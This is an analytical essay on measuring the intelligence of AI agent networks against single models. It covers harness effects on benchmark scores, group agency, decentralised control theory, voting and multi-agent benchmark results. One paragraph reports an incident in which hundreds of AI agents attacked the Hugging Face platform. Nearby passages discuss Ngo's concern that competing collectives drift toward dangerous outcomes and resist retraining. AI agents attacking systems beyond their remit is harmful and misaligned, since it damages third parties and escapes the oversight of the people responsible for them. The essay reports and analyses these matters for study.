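Testers face this decision even with a single language model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. To play them, a model needs a harness, software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can consult. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses. The model's "reasoning effort" setting controls how much it thinks before it moves.

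| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense conversations that grow too long. The harness made far more difference than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best result in the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best in the Standard harness.

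In Legg and Hutter's terms, ARC Prize tested two agents that share a model. A policy depends on the whole history, so a harness that discards part of that history changes the policy, even though the model is the same. The model cannot play on its own, so neither 62.7% nor 99.9% is the score of the model alone.

OpenAI had made a similar argument two months earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of its staff reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% with a modified one. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The two concluded that tests rarely measure models in isolation. OpenAI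 has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the settings, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. It keeps the Standard harness because the harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In effect, this draws the system's boundary tightly around the model, which has to manage its own memory. That is reasonable for comparing models, but less informative for a customer who will use the model with all its features switched on.

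ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It is not obvious that a tester should also treat the Provider Adapter's memory as separate from the model, though one could, because people use their own memories during the test and nobody adjusts their scores for that.

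Whatever boundary a tester chooses must be the same on both sides of a comparison. TNW admitted that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The same mistake is easy to make with networks, because a network usually includes a message store, shared notes and a router. If it beats a single model that keeps losing track of its earlier work, the shared notes may explain more of the improvement than the additional members do.

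### People inside the network

Many networks also include people, who choose between drafts, approve actions or correct mistakes. A tester can still score such a network, since Legg and Hutter allow even a policy that consists of a human pressing buttons. But it would be misleading to treat the result as the score of the machines alone.

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to slight, unintended movements by the questioner, and that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse could do arithmetic only together with the questioner. A tester can check a network the same way, by giving the human role to somebody who can follow the procedure but can't do the task.

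The number of times a person steps in is a poor measure of how much they contribute. Choosing the best of eight suggestions supplies up to three bits of information, so twenty such choices supply up to 60 bits, enough to pick out one sequence from more than a billion billion. An expert could therefore use twenty clicks to get a respectable result from a program that makes random suggestions. A supervisor who approves every request, however many there are, contributes no information, and a one-line program could replace them without changing the score.

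Comparing the network with its parts gives a better idea. In this invented example, two networks each complete 75 of 100 tasks.

| | Machines alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 70 | 20 | 75 |
| Network Q | 10 | 70 | 75 |

One could fairly credit most of P's result to its machines. Q is mainly a capable person with some help, so its score of 75 provides almost no evidence about AI.

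A tester could also make the person part of the environment and let the network consult them. The test would then also measure how well the network judges when to ask for help. For a fair comparison, every system would need access to the same person, and each question would have to reduce the system's reward. Otherwise a program that forwarded every task to the person would score as well as the person.

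None of this covers people who decide what the network is for, and it is often unclear whose objectives a network has.

### Ability without a common goal

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal comes from the environment. When a tester scores a network as a single agent, there is one stream of rewards and therefore one goal, which the tester can pass on to every member. Outside the test, no environment supplies such rewards. The members' aims come from their training and their users' instructions, and these aims may conflict.

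Suppose one member of a network buys for a customer, another sells for a shop, and they always agree on a price of $70 when any price from $0 to $100 is possible. In an environment that rewards low prices, the network's reward is 0.3. In one that rewards high prices, it is 0.7. If the two environments have equal weight, the average is 0.5, as it would be at any other fixed price. A network that adjusted to the reward would settle on $0 in the first environment and $100 in the second, and average 1. The two members may be excellent negotiators, but the network scores badly because each pursues its owner's goal regardless of what the environment rewards.

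Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, treats ability and motivation as separate questions. A system might be able to run a company but have no inclination to do so. He lists six traits, each a matter of degree, that make a system goal-directed: awareness of itself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to large-scale and long-term effects, coherence, and flexibility. Of these, the buyer and the seller most clearly lack coherence, which requires the whole system to work towards the plan it judges best.

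The formula doesn't separate ability from agreement on goals, so a capable network whose members pursue different goals scores as unintelligent. A tester who wants to measure ability alone could give all the members the same instructions during the test. The result would show what the network could do if its members worked toward the same goal, but it would be a poor predictor of what the network will do once each member goes back to working for its owner.

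### When a group has aims of its own

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) sets out conditions for a group to be an agent. An agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. Its beliefs and aims must also fit together reasonably well and fit the facts. They think companies and courts can meet these conditions, but a crowd that merely happens to move in one direction does not.

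The requirement that a group's beliefs be consistent is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose three models assess a drug, and all use the rule that a regulator should approve it only if it is both safe and effective.

| | Safe? | Effective? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model's views are consistent, yet majorities hold that the drug is safe, that it is effective and that the regulator should reject it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can rule out such contradictions in every case. The group can avoid this one by voting only on safety and effectiveness and deriving the decision from the results. It would then approve the drug, although two of its three members would reject it. List and Pettit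 take cases like this as a reason to think a group's attitudes are not just a summary of its members' attitudes.

A network that votes on each question separately still has a policy, which is all the formula requires of an agent, so it has a universal intelligence score. It could even score well if most tasks involved a single question. But List and Pettit's standards for a group agent require a coherent set of beliefs and aims, and the network would not meet them until its designers gave it some way to notice and resolve contradictions.

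In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo argues that a collective AGI would probably be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AGI, because members with different goals would pull in different directions. But he adds that competition between members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees, even if no company that clears their forests means them harm.

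The counterexample shows that a group in competition can move steadily towards an outcome that none of its members chose, though not quite that the group has a goal. Such a group may be just as hard to stop as one that does. Ngo adds that retraining it could be difficult. Developers can train a single AGI as a whole on a new objective, but with a collective they may not know which member deserves credit for a joint result. He refers to a problem described by Sunehag and colleagues in 2017, in which one agent's early attempts at a new skill get in the way of the others, so the group's reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying.

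His claim about collectives also depends on where the members' goals come from. Members trained separately for different owners will often disagree. Copies of one model with the same instructions might disagree much less, and a large group of them could be nearly as coherent as a single system.

### Testing a network for agency

One could test experimentally whether a network is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

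Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter then reverses the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. Trying to go right would now succeed only 30% of the time. If the mouse switches to going left, it has adapted to the consequences of its actions and passes the test.

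The experimenter can also cut causal links to find out the mouse's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adapting to where the cheese is. Something that kept changing after this second link was cut would be changing for some other reason, and would not be making a decision.

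Under this definition, many things that Legg and Hutter would score are not agents. A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat itself. They treat most policies produced by reinforcement learning the same way, because these stay fixed once training ends. A language model is presumably an intermediate case, because a user can tell it, like a person, that the consequences of its actions have changed.

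The test would be easier to run on a network of programs than on a company, since an experimenter can restart programs and change their rewards, but it could require too many experiments. For each pair of variables, the basic procedure checks whether changing one affects the other, and it repeats the check for every possible combination of settings of the remaining variables. The model also has a second variable for each event, which represents the rule governing that event. The mouse example has six variables, and if each had only two settings, the procedure would need up to 480 comparisons. A network of ten members with one decision each and a common reward has 22 variables and would need up to about 480 million. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist, but an experimenter would probably still have to describe a large network in much less detail.

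The number of agents in a system, and their goals, can depend on how detailed the description is. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a common design for learning systems in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each possible action and an "actor" chooses the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed description has two agents, a critic whose goal is accurate prediction and an actor whose goal is a high rating. A coarser description has one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. Only the combination pursues reward, so someone who checked the members' goals one at a time could easily miss the group's goal.

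When a human and a robot work towards exactly the same goal, the test also assigns all their decisions to a single agent, an error that Kenton and colleagues hope to correct. Until then, the test would count ten machines with a pooled reward as one agent, but could count the same machines as ten agents if each had a private reward. It can also miss an agent whose decisions affect only another agent's reward, which might happen in a network whose members help one another.

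*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method for finding an agent in one version of a causal model and none in another that is essentially the same. It proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. A continuous measure would suit networks better, because a yes-or-no answer can't test Ngo's claim that collectives are less goal-directed than single systems.

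TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports on a review by METR and Redwood Research of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, and about 700 of them took part. The counts alone are not enough to determine whether this was one agent with 700 members, one with 1,200, or hundreds of agents whose aims happened to coincide. Agents built on the same models would probably behave alike to some extent even without a common plan. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing whether the group would have changed course as a whole if its actions had had a different result.

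## What is lost and gained when work is split up

A network whose members all pursue the same goal can still do worse than a single machine, because each member acts on only part of the network's information. How much worse it does depends on what information the members can exchange. If computation takes no time or other resources, a simple proof shows that splitting up the work can never raise the best achievable score.

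### One machine can copy any network

Take a network of $n$ members that receives one reward as a group. In each round, member $i$ gets its own observation and takes its own action $a^i$. Let $h$ be everything the members have seen and done so far, taken together, and let $h^i$ be the part of it that member $i$ knows. If the members exchange no messages, the probability of a joint action is the product of their separate probabilities:

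$$\pi_{\text{net}}(a^1,\dots,a^n \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid h^i)$$

Now suppose that one machine receives all the observations and controls all the actions.

1. The machine knows $h$, so it also knows every $h^i$.
2. It can run each member's program on the history that this member would have had, and take the actions that come out. If the members would have exchanged messages, the machine can pass these between the programs internally, with the same delays and errors.
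3. It then behaves exactly as the network would in every environment, so it gets the same score.

Every policy open to the network is therefore open to the machine. The machine also has policies that the network may lack, such as one in which the first member's action depends on something only the second member saw. If $N$ is the set of policies open to the network and $S$ is the set open to the machine, $N$ is contained in $S$, and the best of a larger set cannot be worse than the best of a smaller one:

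$$\max_{\pi \in N} \Upsilon(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in S} \Upsilon(\pi)$$

The two sides are equal if members can communicate instantly, without limit and without using any resources. Each member can then tell all the others everything it sees before anyone acts. They all know $h$, so each can work out what the best single machine would do and carry out its own part. If any of these three conditions fails, the two sides may not be equal, though they can still be on tasks that need little or no communication.

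The proof compares the best possible network with the best possible machine, so it doesn't imply that any particular machine beats any particular network. A perfect router can outscore both members it chooses between, but a single machine containing the router and both members would score the same as the network.

### A game with two bits

A small game shows how much a network can lose. Two members each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and then each names a bit. They earn 1 if both name the exclusive-or of the two bits they saw (0 if the bits are the same, 1 if they differ), and nothing otherwise. A machine that sees both bits earns 1 every time.

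| Messages | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| One bit, sent one way | 0.5 |
| One bit each way | 1.0 |
| One bit each way, each wrong 10% of the time | 0.81 |

Without messages, each member knows only its own bit, and the other bit is equally likely to make the answer 0 or 1, so each member is right half the time whatever it does. The best they can do is be right at the same time, for example by both always naming 0.

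If the first member sends its bit to the second, the second can always answer correctly. But the first still has no information about the second's bit, and the reward requires both to be right, so the average reward stays at 0.5. If each member sends its bit to the other, both can always answer correctly.

In the last row, both members trust the messages they receive, so they succeed only if both messages are correct, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If more than about 29% of messages are wrong, the members do better by always naming 0. If each member sends its bit three times and the other goes by the majority, the average rises from 0.81 to about 0.94.

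The game takes very little code to describe, so Legg and Hutter's formula would give it enough weight to affect the score. A network with poor communication loses some of its score on simple environments as well as complex ones.

### Teams that know different things

The two members in this game are what the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner called a team, because they share one objective but have different information. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, trace the study of decentralised decisions to Marschak and Radner's work on organisations, where each member acts once, and to Hans Witsenhausen's later work on problems that unfold over time. Mahajan and Mannan describe a team by its information structure, or who knows what and when. Members might share everything immediately, after a fixed delay or at regular intervals, or they might share nothing.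 A single decision-maker who remembers everything is a team with one member.

How much a team loses by not sharing all its information depends on the penalty for a misunderstanding. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of two rescuers looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, lose 10 if both enter the wrong one, and incur a penalty if they choose different doors.

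A planner who sees both signals and sends both rescuers through the same door earns 6 on average. If the penalty for splitting up is 2, separate rescuers should follow their own signals, which earns 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals earns −0.4, so they should ignore them and always enter the same door, which earns 0. The signals are equally good in both cases, but the rescuers receive different ones 32% of the time, so following them is worse than ignoring them once the penalty exceeds 18.75.

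Planning is also harder for a team. A single decision-maker can summarise the past as a set of probabilities about the present state of the world and plan from there. Mahajan and Mannan explain why this doesn't work directly for a team, using the example of two radio devices that share a channel. A transmission fails if both devices send at once, so each device's best choice depends on whether the other has anything to send. If the other device always transmits when it can, the first can infer from its silence that it has nothing waiting. If the other sometimes holds back, the first can infer much less. The probabilities each member should use therefore depend on the rule the other follows, so nobody can choose the rules one at a time.

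Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compared how hard it is to find the best policy for one agent and for several. Their problems have a fixed number of rounds, smaller than the number of states the world can be in. If one agent sees the whole state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. If one agent sees only part of the state, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. If two or more agents each see something different, provably no method runs in polynomial time, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 10, the exponential $2^{10}$ is 1,024, while the doubly exponential $2^{2^{10}}$ has 309 digits.

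Their proof builds a short game around a large tiling puzzle. The puzzle might have, for example, a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells and a set of tiles, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Forty coin tosses pick two cells. Each of the team's two members learns the position of one cell and names a tile for it, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. A machine that saw both positions would only have to find two tiles that fit. The members don't know each other's position, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid, which has more than a million cells.

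This result describes the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified useful classes of team problem solvable in polynomial time. They also found that communication can improve a team's performance, but allowing it did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class they considered.

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't depend on how hard it is to find a policy, so none of this lowers the score of the best possible team. It does suggest that real teams will often fall short of that score. Developers may instead let each member improve its own behaviour while the others stay the same, but this can stop short of the best joint policy. Suppose two members earn 0 if both use an old method, 10 if both use a new one, and −5 if they use different ones. Neither can gain by switching alone, so they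 may keep using the old method indefinitely. Garrido-Merchán proves that the gap between the joint policy where improvement stops and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

Teams can also learn conventions that work equally well but are incompatible. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents score only if they choose the same symbol. One pair learns to choose 0, another learns to choose 1, and both get full marks. If an agent from one pair works with an agent from the other, they score nothing. Replacing a member with one that did just as well in another network can therefore reduce a team's score to zero.

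### Rewriting a team as one coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turn a team problem into a problem for a single agent without giving that agent everybody's information. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what every member knows. Because the best action may depend on something only one member has seen, the coordinator gives the members rules instead of choosing their actions directly. The members then mechanically apply these rules, such as "if your private signal is 0, go left; if it is 1, go right".

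They illustrate this with two members who see the same public bit, each see one private bit, and each choose between two actions. A member's strategy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of public and private bit, so each member has $2^4 = 16$ strategies and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator can instead consider each value of the public bit separately. For each value, a member has four possible rules for choosing an action based on the private bit. That gives 16 pairs per value, or 32 pairs to check. Both searches find the same best result.

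Nayyar and colleagues prove that this works for problems with many rounds, provided that the members never lose the information they have in common. The coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a partly hidden state, so the standard methods apply. The team and the coordinator can achieve the same rewards.

The difficulty is now the number of rules. If three members each have eight possible private observations and four actions, each member has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible rules, as Garrido-Merchán calculates, and together they have about 280 trillion combinations for a single round. The method is practical mainly when the members have little private information.

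The input-output argument shows only that a network has a policy. The theorem adds some support for the claim that a network is an agent, because the coordinator also has something like beliefs and uses them to pursue a single goal. These beliefs are probabilities about the world and about what each member has privately seen. The coordinator need not be a separate machine. All the members know what it would know, so if they have agreed on its strategy beforehand, each can work out the rules for itself.

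But the equivalent agent has much less information than the all-seeing machine in the proof. In the two-bit game without messages, the members have no information in common, so the coordinator sees nothing. It chooses among 16 pairs of rules and earns at most 0.5, the same as the team. Its actions are rules for the members rather than the members' own actions, so it is an agent in a rewritten environment that contains the members. The theorem also requires a shared objective, so it does not apply to a network in which one member buys for a customer and another sells for a shop.

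### Why real networks can still win

The proof that splitting work never helps requires a machine that can receive every observation and run every member's program before the next action is due. Real machines have limited memory and speed. Genewein and colleagues list physical limits that apply even to a superintelligence, including how much information fits into a finite space and how fast anything can compute. The speed of light also rules out the instant messages that would let a network match the ideal machine.

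The argument still holds if the single machine has the network's combined resources. A machine that is as fast as ten members together and has as much memory as all of them can run their programs in turn, losing only some time in switching between them. A network can therefore have an advantage only over a machine with less than the network's combined resources. This is common, since ten ordinary machines are often easier to obtain than one machine ten times as large. The largest single models also run on many chips, and Genewein and colleagues note that moving data between thousands of chips can severely limit how much of their computing power is usable. Communication can therefore slow a single large model too.

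Language models have a further limit, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can consider at once. Suppose somebody needs to check 1,000 documents for contradictions and a model's window holds 100 of them. Ten members can cover the collection if each reads 100. If the task is to find the earliest date in the collection, each member can report one date and nothing is lost. If the task is to find two documents that contradict each other, only about 10% of all pairs are read by the same member. To cover every pair, one could split the collection into 20 bundles of 50 and give each pair of bundles to a different member. That takes 190 members, who read 19,000 documents in total, counting repeats. The members could also exchange summaries, but a summary may leave out the detail that shows the contradiction.

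Networks can also save time, but only on work that can be done in parallel. If a job takes one machine 100 hours, and ten of those hours are spent on steps that must be done in sequence, ten machines need at least 19 hours, a hundred need almost 11, and no number of machines can finish in less than ten. This saving would raise a network's score only if the test were timed.

AI systems may lose less by splitting up work than people do, because they can communicate much faster. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could fairly literally talk to every employee, so a large organisation would need fewer layers of management. Faster communication would help less when the receiving model cannot fit all the messages into its context window.

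### Voting and shared mistakes

Genewein and colleagues think human groups owe their collective intelligence mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Diversity can help even when all members do the same task, as long as they make different mistakes. As in the earlier voting example, three independent solvers that are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions reach a correct majority 78.4% of the time. All three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$.

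Models with similar training are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that on 80% of questions the three solvers give one shared answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that they answer independently on the rest. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.784 = 0.717.$$

The gain from voting shrinks from 8.4 percentage points to 1.7, and adding members does little to restore it.

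| Members | Independent | One shared answer 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 71.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 76.0% |

When its members share answers, the group can never be right more than 76% of the time, however many members it has. Adding a hundred more copies of the same model may therefore help less than adding one model that makes different mistakes.

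Checking answers helps more than voting. If a reliable test can recognise a correct answer, as a proof checker can in mathematics, only one member of the group needs to be right. Three independent solvers then succeed 97.3% of the time. With shared answers they succeed 75.5% of the time, which is still better than a vote among eleven such solvers.

None of this contradicts the proof, because a single machine with enough memory could run three different solvers and count the votes itself. The benefit comes from having different solvers, and a network is one convenient way to have them. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open research question whether a group of identical language models can get a similar benefit from different prompts or contexts. They add that today's AI groups often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

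Diversity can also make coordination harder. Identical members make the same mistakes, but they can predict one another well and are likely to share conventions. Members that developed separately may catch more of each other's errors but fail at tasks as simple as choosing the same symbol. A network that mostly votes on answers should therefore benefit from variety, while one whose members must act at the same moment without communicating may do better with identical members.

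### Definitions that charge for resources

Since networks owe their advantages to limits on resources, one might want the definition of intelligence to include those limits, as several people have proposed. In definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, Ray Kurzweil describes intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, and Pei Wang describes it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. In 2019, François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had.

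A network that pools its experience can look different under definitions like Chollet's. Drexler's fleet of 10,000 cars will meet a hazard that one car would meet once in a thousand years after about five weeks on average, but by then the cars will have driven for about a thousand years in total. Relative to the experience it uses, the fleet learns no more efficiently than a single car, and its advantage is that the cars share what they learn.

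Legg and Hutter consider limits on computing resources either superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. If such limits are unavoidable, every agent is already subject to them, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are not, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter do regard intelligence per unit of computation as important, but as a separate quantity. They also point out that their formula already rewards an agent for learning quickly from data.

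Legg and Hutter's argument works well for deciding whether a system is intelligent. It is less helpful for comparing a network with a single machine, because all systems have limits, but some have tighter limits than others. Two systems can be subject to the same physics while one uses ten thousand times as many chips.

Dividing the score by the resources used is a poor solution because it can rank a trivial program above much more capable systems. Suppose a network completes 80 of 100 tasks with 10 units of computation, a single machine completes 70 with 1 unit, and a trivial program completes one easy task with a hundredth of a unit. The network gets 8 tasks per unit, the machine gets 70, and the trivial program gets 100.

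One could instead subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit. The network then scores $80 - 10\lambda$ and the machine scores $70 - \lambda$, so the network is ahead only if $\lambda$ is less than about 1.1 tasks. Somebody has to choose $\lambda$, as with the reference machine, and the choice can reverse the ranking.

A tester can give the single machine and the network equal amounts of computation, which avoids having to decide how many extra completed tasks would justify using more. If the network uses 10 units, the single machine also gets 10, which it might use to run for longer or to try each task several times. The tester then checks whether it still completes fewer tasks than the network. The tester must still decide which computation to count. If ten specialists each needed their own training, counting only the computation used during the test would understate what the network requires.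 If a company had already trained them all for other purposes, counting all of that training would overstate the computation needed by someone who wants to use the network now.

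## What tests of AI networks against single systems show

Few published tests give a network of language models and a single model the same amount of computation. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a network must also do better across many kinds of task to count as more intelligent, and a large gain on one kind may not be enough. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the broadest tests, which covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organising the agents.

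### One agent and four networks on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, of which the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked as a single agent and then in four kinds of network:

- In an independent network, the members work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised network, an orchestrator divides up the task and checks what the members send back.
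- In a decentralised network, the members debate for several rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid network has an orchestrator but also lets members message each other.

The average success rates were as follows.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised network | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
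| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

In relative terms, the centralised network did 81% better than the single agent in finance and 50% worse in planning. If the six benchmarks have equal weight, the single agent averages 45.5% and the centralised network about 44%, but different weights could easily put the network ahead.

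The last column overstates how well networks do, because it shows the network that did best on each benchmark, chosen after the results were in. But if somebody could tell in advance which of the five systems suits each kind of task, always using that system would give an average of 51.4%, or 5.9 points more than the single agent. Finance accounts for 4.7 of those points.

Logs of the runs show why the results for finance and planning differed so much. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. The centralised network assigned one member to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every member could already see the inventory. In finance, one member could read the news while another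 went through company filings and a third looked at operations, which gave the orchestrator three useful reports to combine.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts success from features such as the number of tools a task needs and how well a single agent does on it. The model picked the best of the five systems for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it. This is encouraging for a network that could reorganise itself for each task, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the model predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out entirely. A claim to general intelligence depends mostly on unfamiliar tasks, and there is much less evidence that anyone can choose a suitable system for those.

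They say their most robust result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. I'm more cautious than they are, if only because of how they calculated the threshold.

The 45% figure comes from an interaction between a single agent's success and the number of agents, and the evidence for that interaction is only suggestive after the paper's statistical corrections. The finding that still clearly holds is the less surprising one that all the systems do better on tasks that a single agent does well. The results on Workbench and Terminal-Bench also fit the threshold poorly. A network gained on Workbench, where the single agent was well above 45%, and the centralised network lost badly on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent was well below it.

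Kim and colleagues report that independent networks amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The networks failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. They could not have failed 17 times as often, because the single agent already failed about half the time. Checking helped with some mistakes. Single agents lost track of earlier facts at a rate of 16% to 25%, and an orchestrator reduced this to about 8%. Hybrid networks had the most trouble with coordination, probably because their rules were the most complicated.

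Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.) Yet the networks took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, and the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised network. Those two systems had nearly the same average success rate, so they can't have used the same number of tokens. Presumably the match covered reasoning but not all the messages. If so, the networks' losses are stronger evidence than their gains, because the networks used more tokens in total. The two programming benchmarks are also weak evidence either way, since each used only 20 tasks.

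### A large gain that came with more tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a network in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and sent out subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel and reported back. On Anthropic's internal test, this network did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, an even larger figure than the one for finance. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The network divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed to find them.

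This result comes from Anthropic's test of its own product, and the company has not published the test. The network also used far more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic says its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. The company doesn't report how well Opus 4 would have done alone with that many tokens.

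Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. This suggests that much of the network's gain came from doing more searching, but the gain was measured on a different test, so the figure doesn't show what share of it came from tokens. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

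Separate context windows may also have helped, since a single agent might not have had room for all the extra tokens. How much they help depends on the task. Anthropic considers its system a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context and for most programming, which has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

An equal-budget comparison should count a network's messages towards its budget, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) makes explicit. A 1,000-token message uses about 2,000 tokens, because one member writes it and another reads it. The orchestrator's context window also limits how many members can report to it. If the window holds 100,000 tokens and each report takes 2,000, the orchestrator can read at most 50.

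*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with networks on questions that take several steps to answer, such as where the founder of the company that made a certain product was born. Single agents and networks had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a network had to divide among its members. The comparison used four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and two sets of questions. Averaged over the models and both sets, the share of correct answers was as follows.

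| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Members in sequence | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

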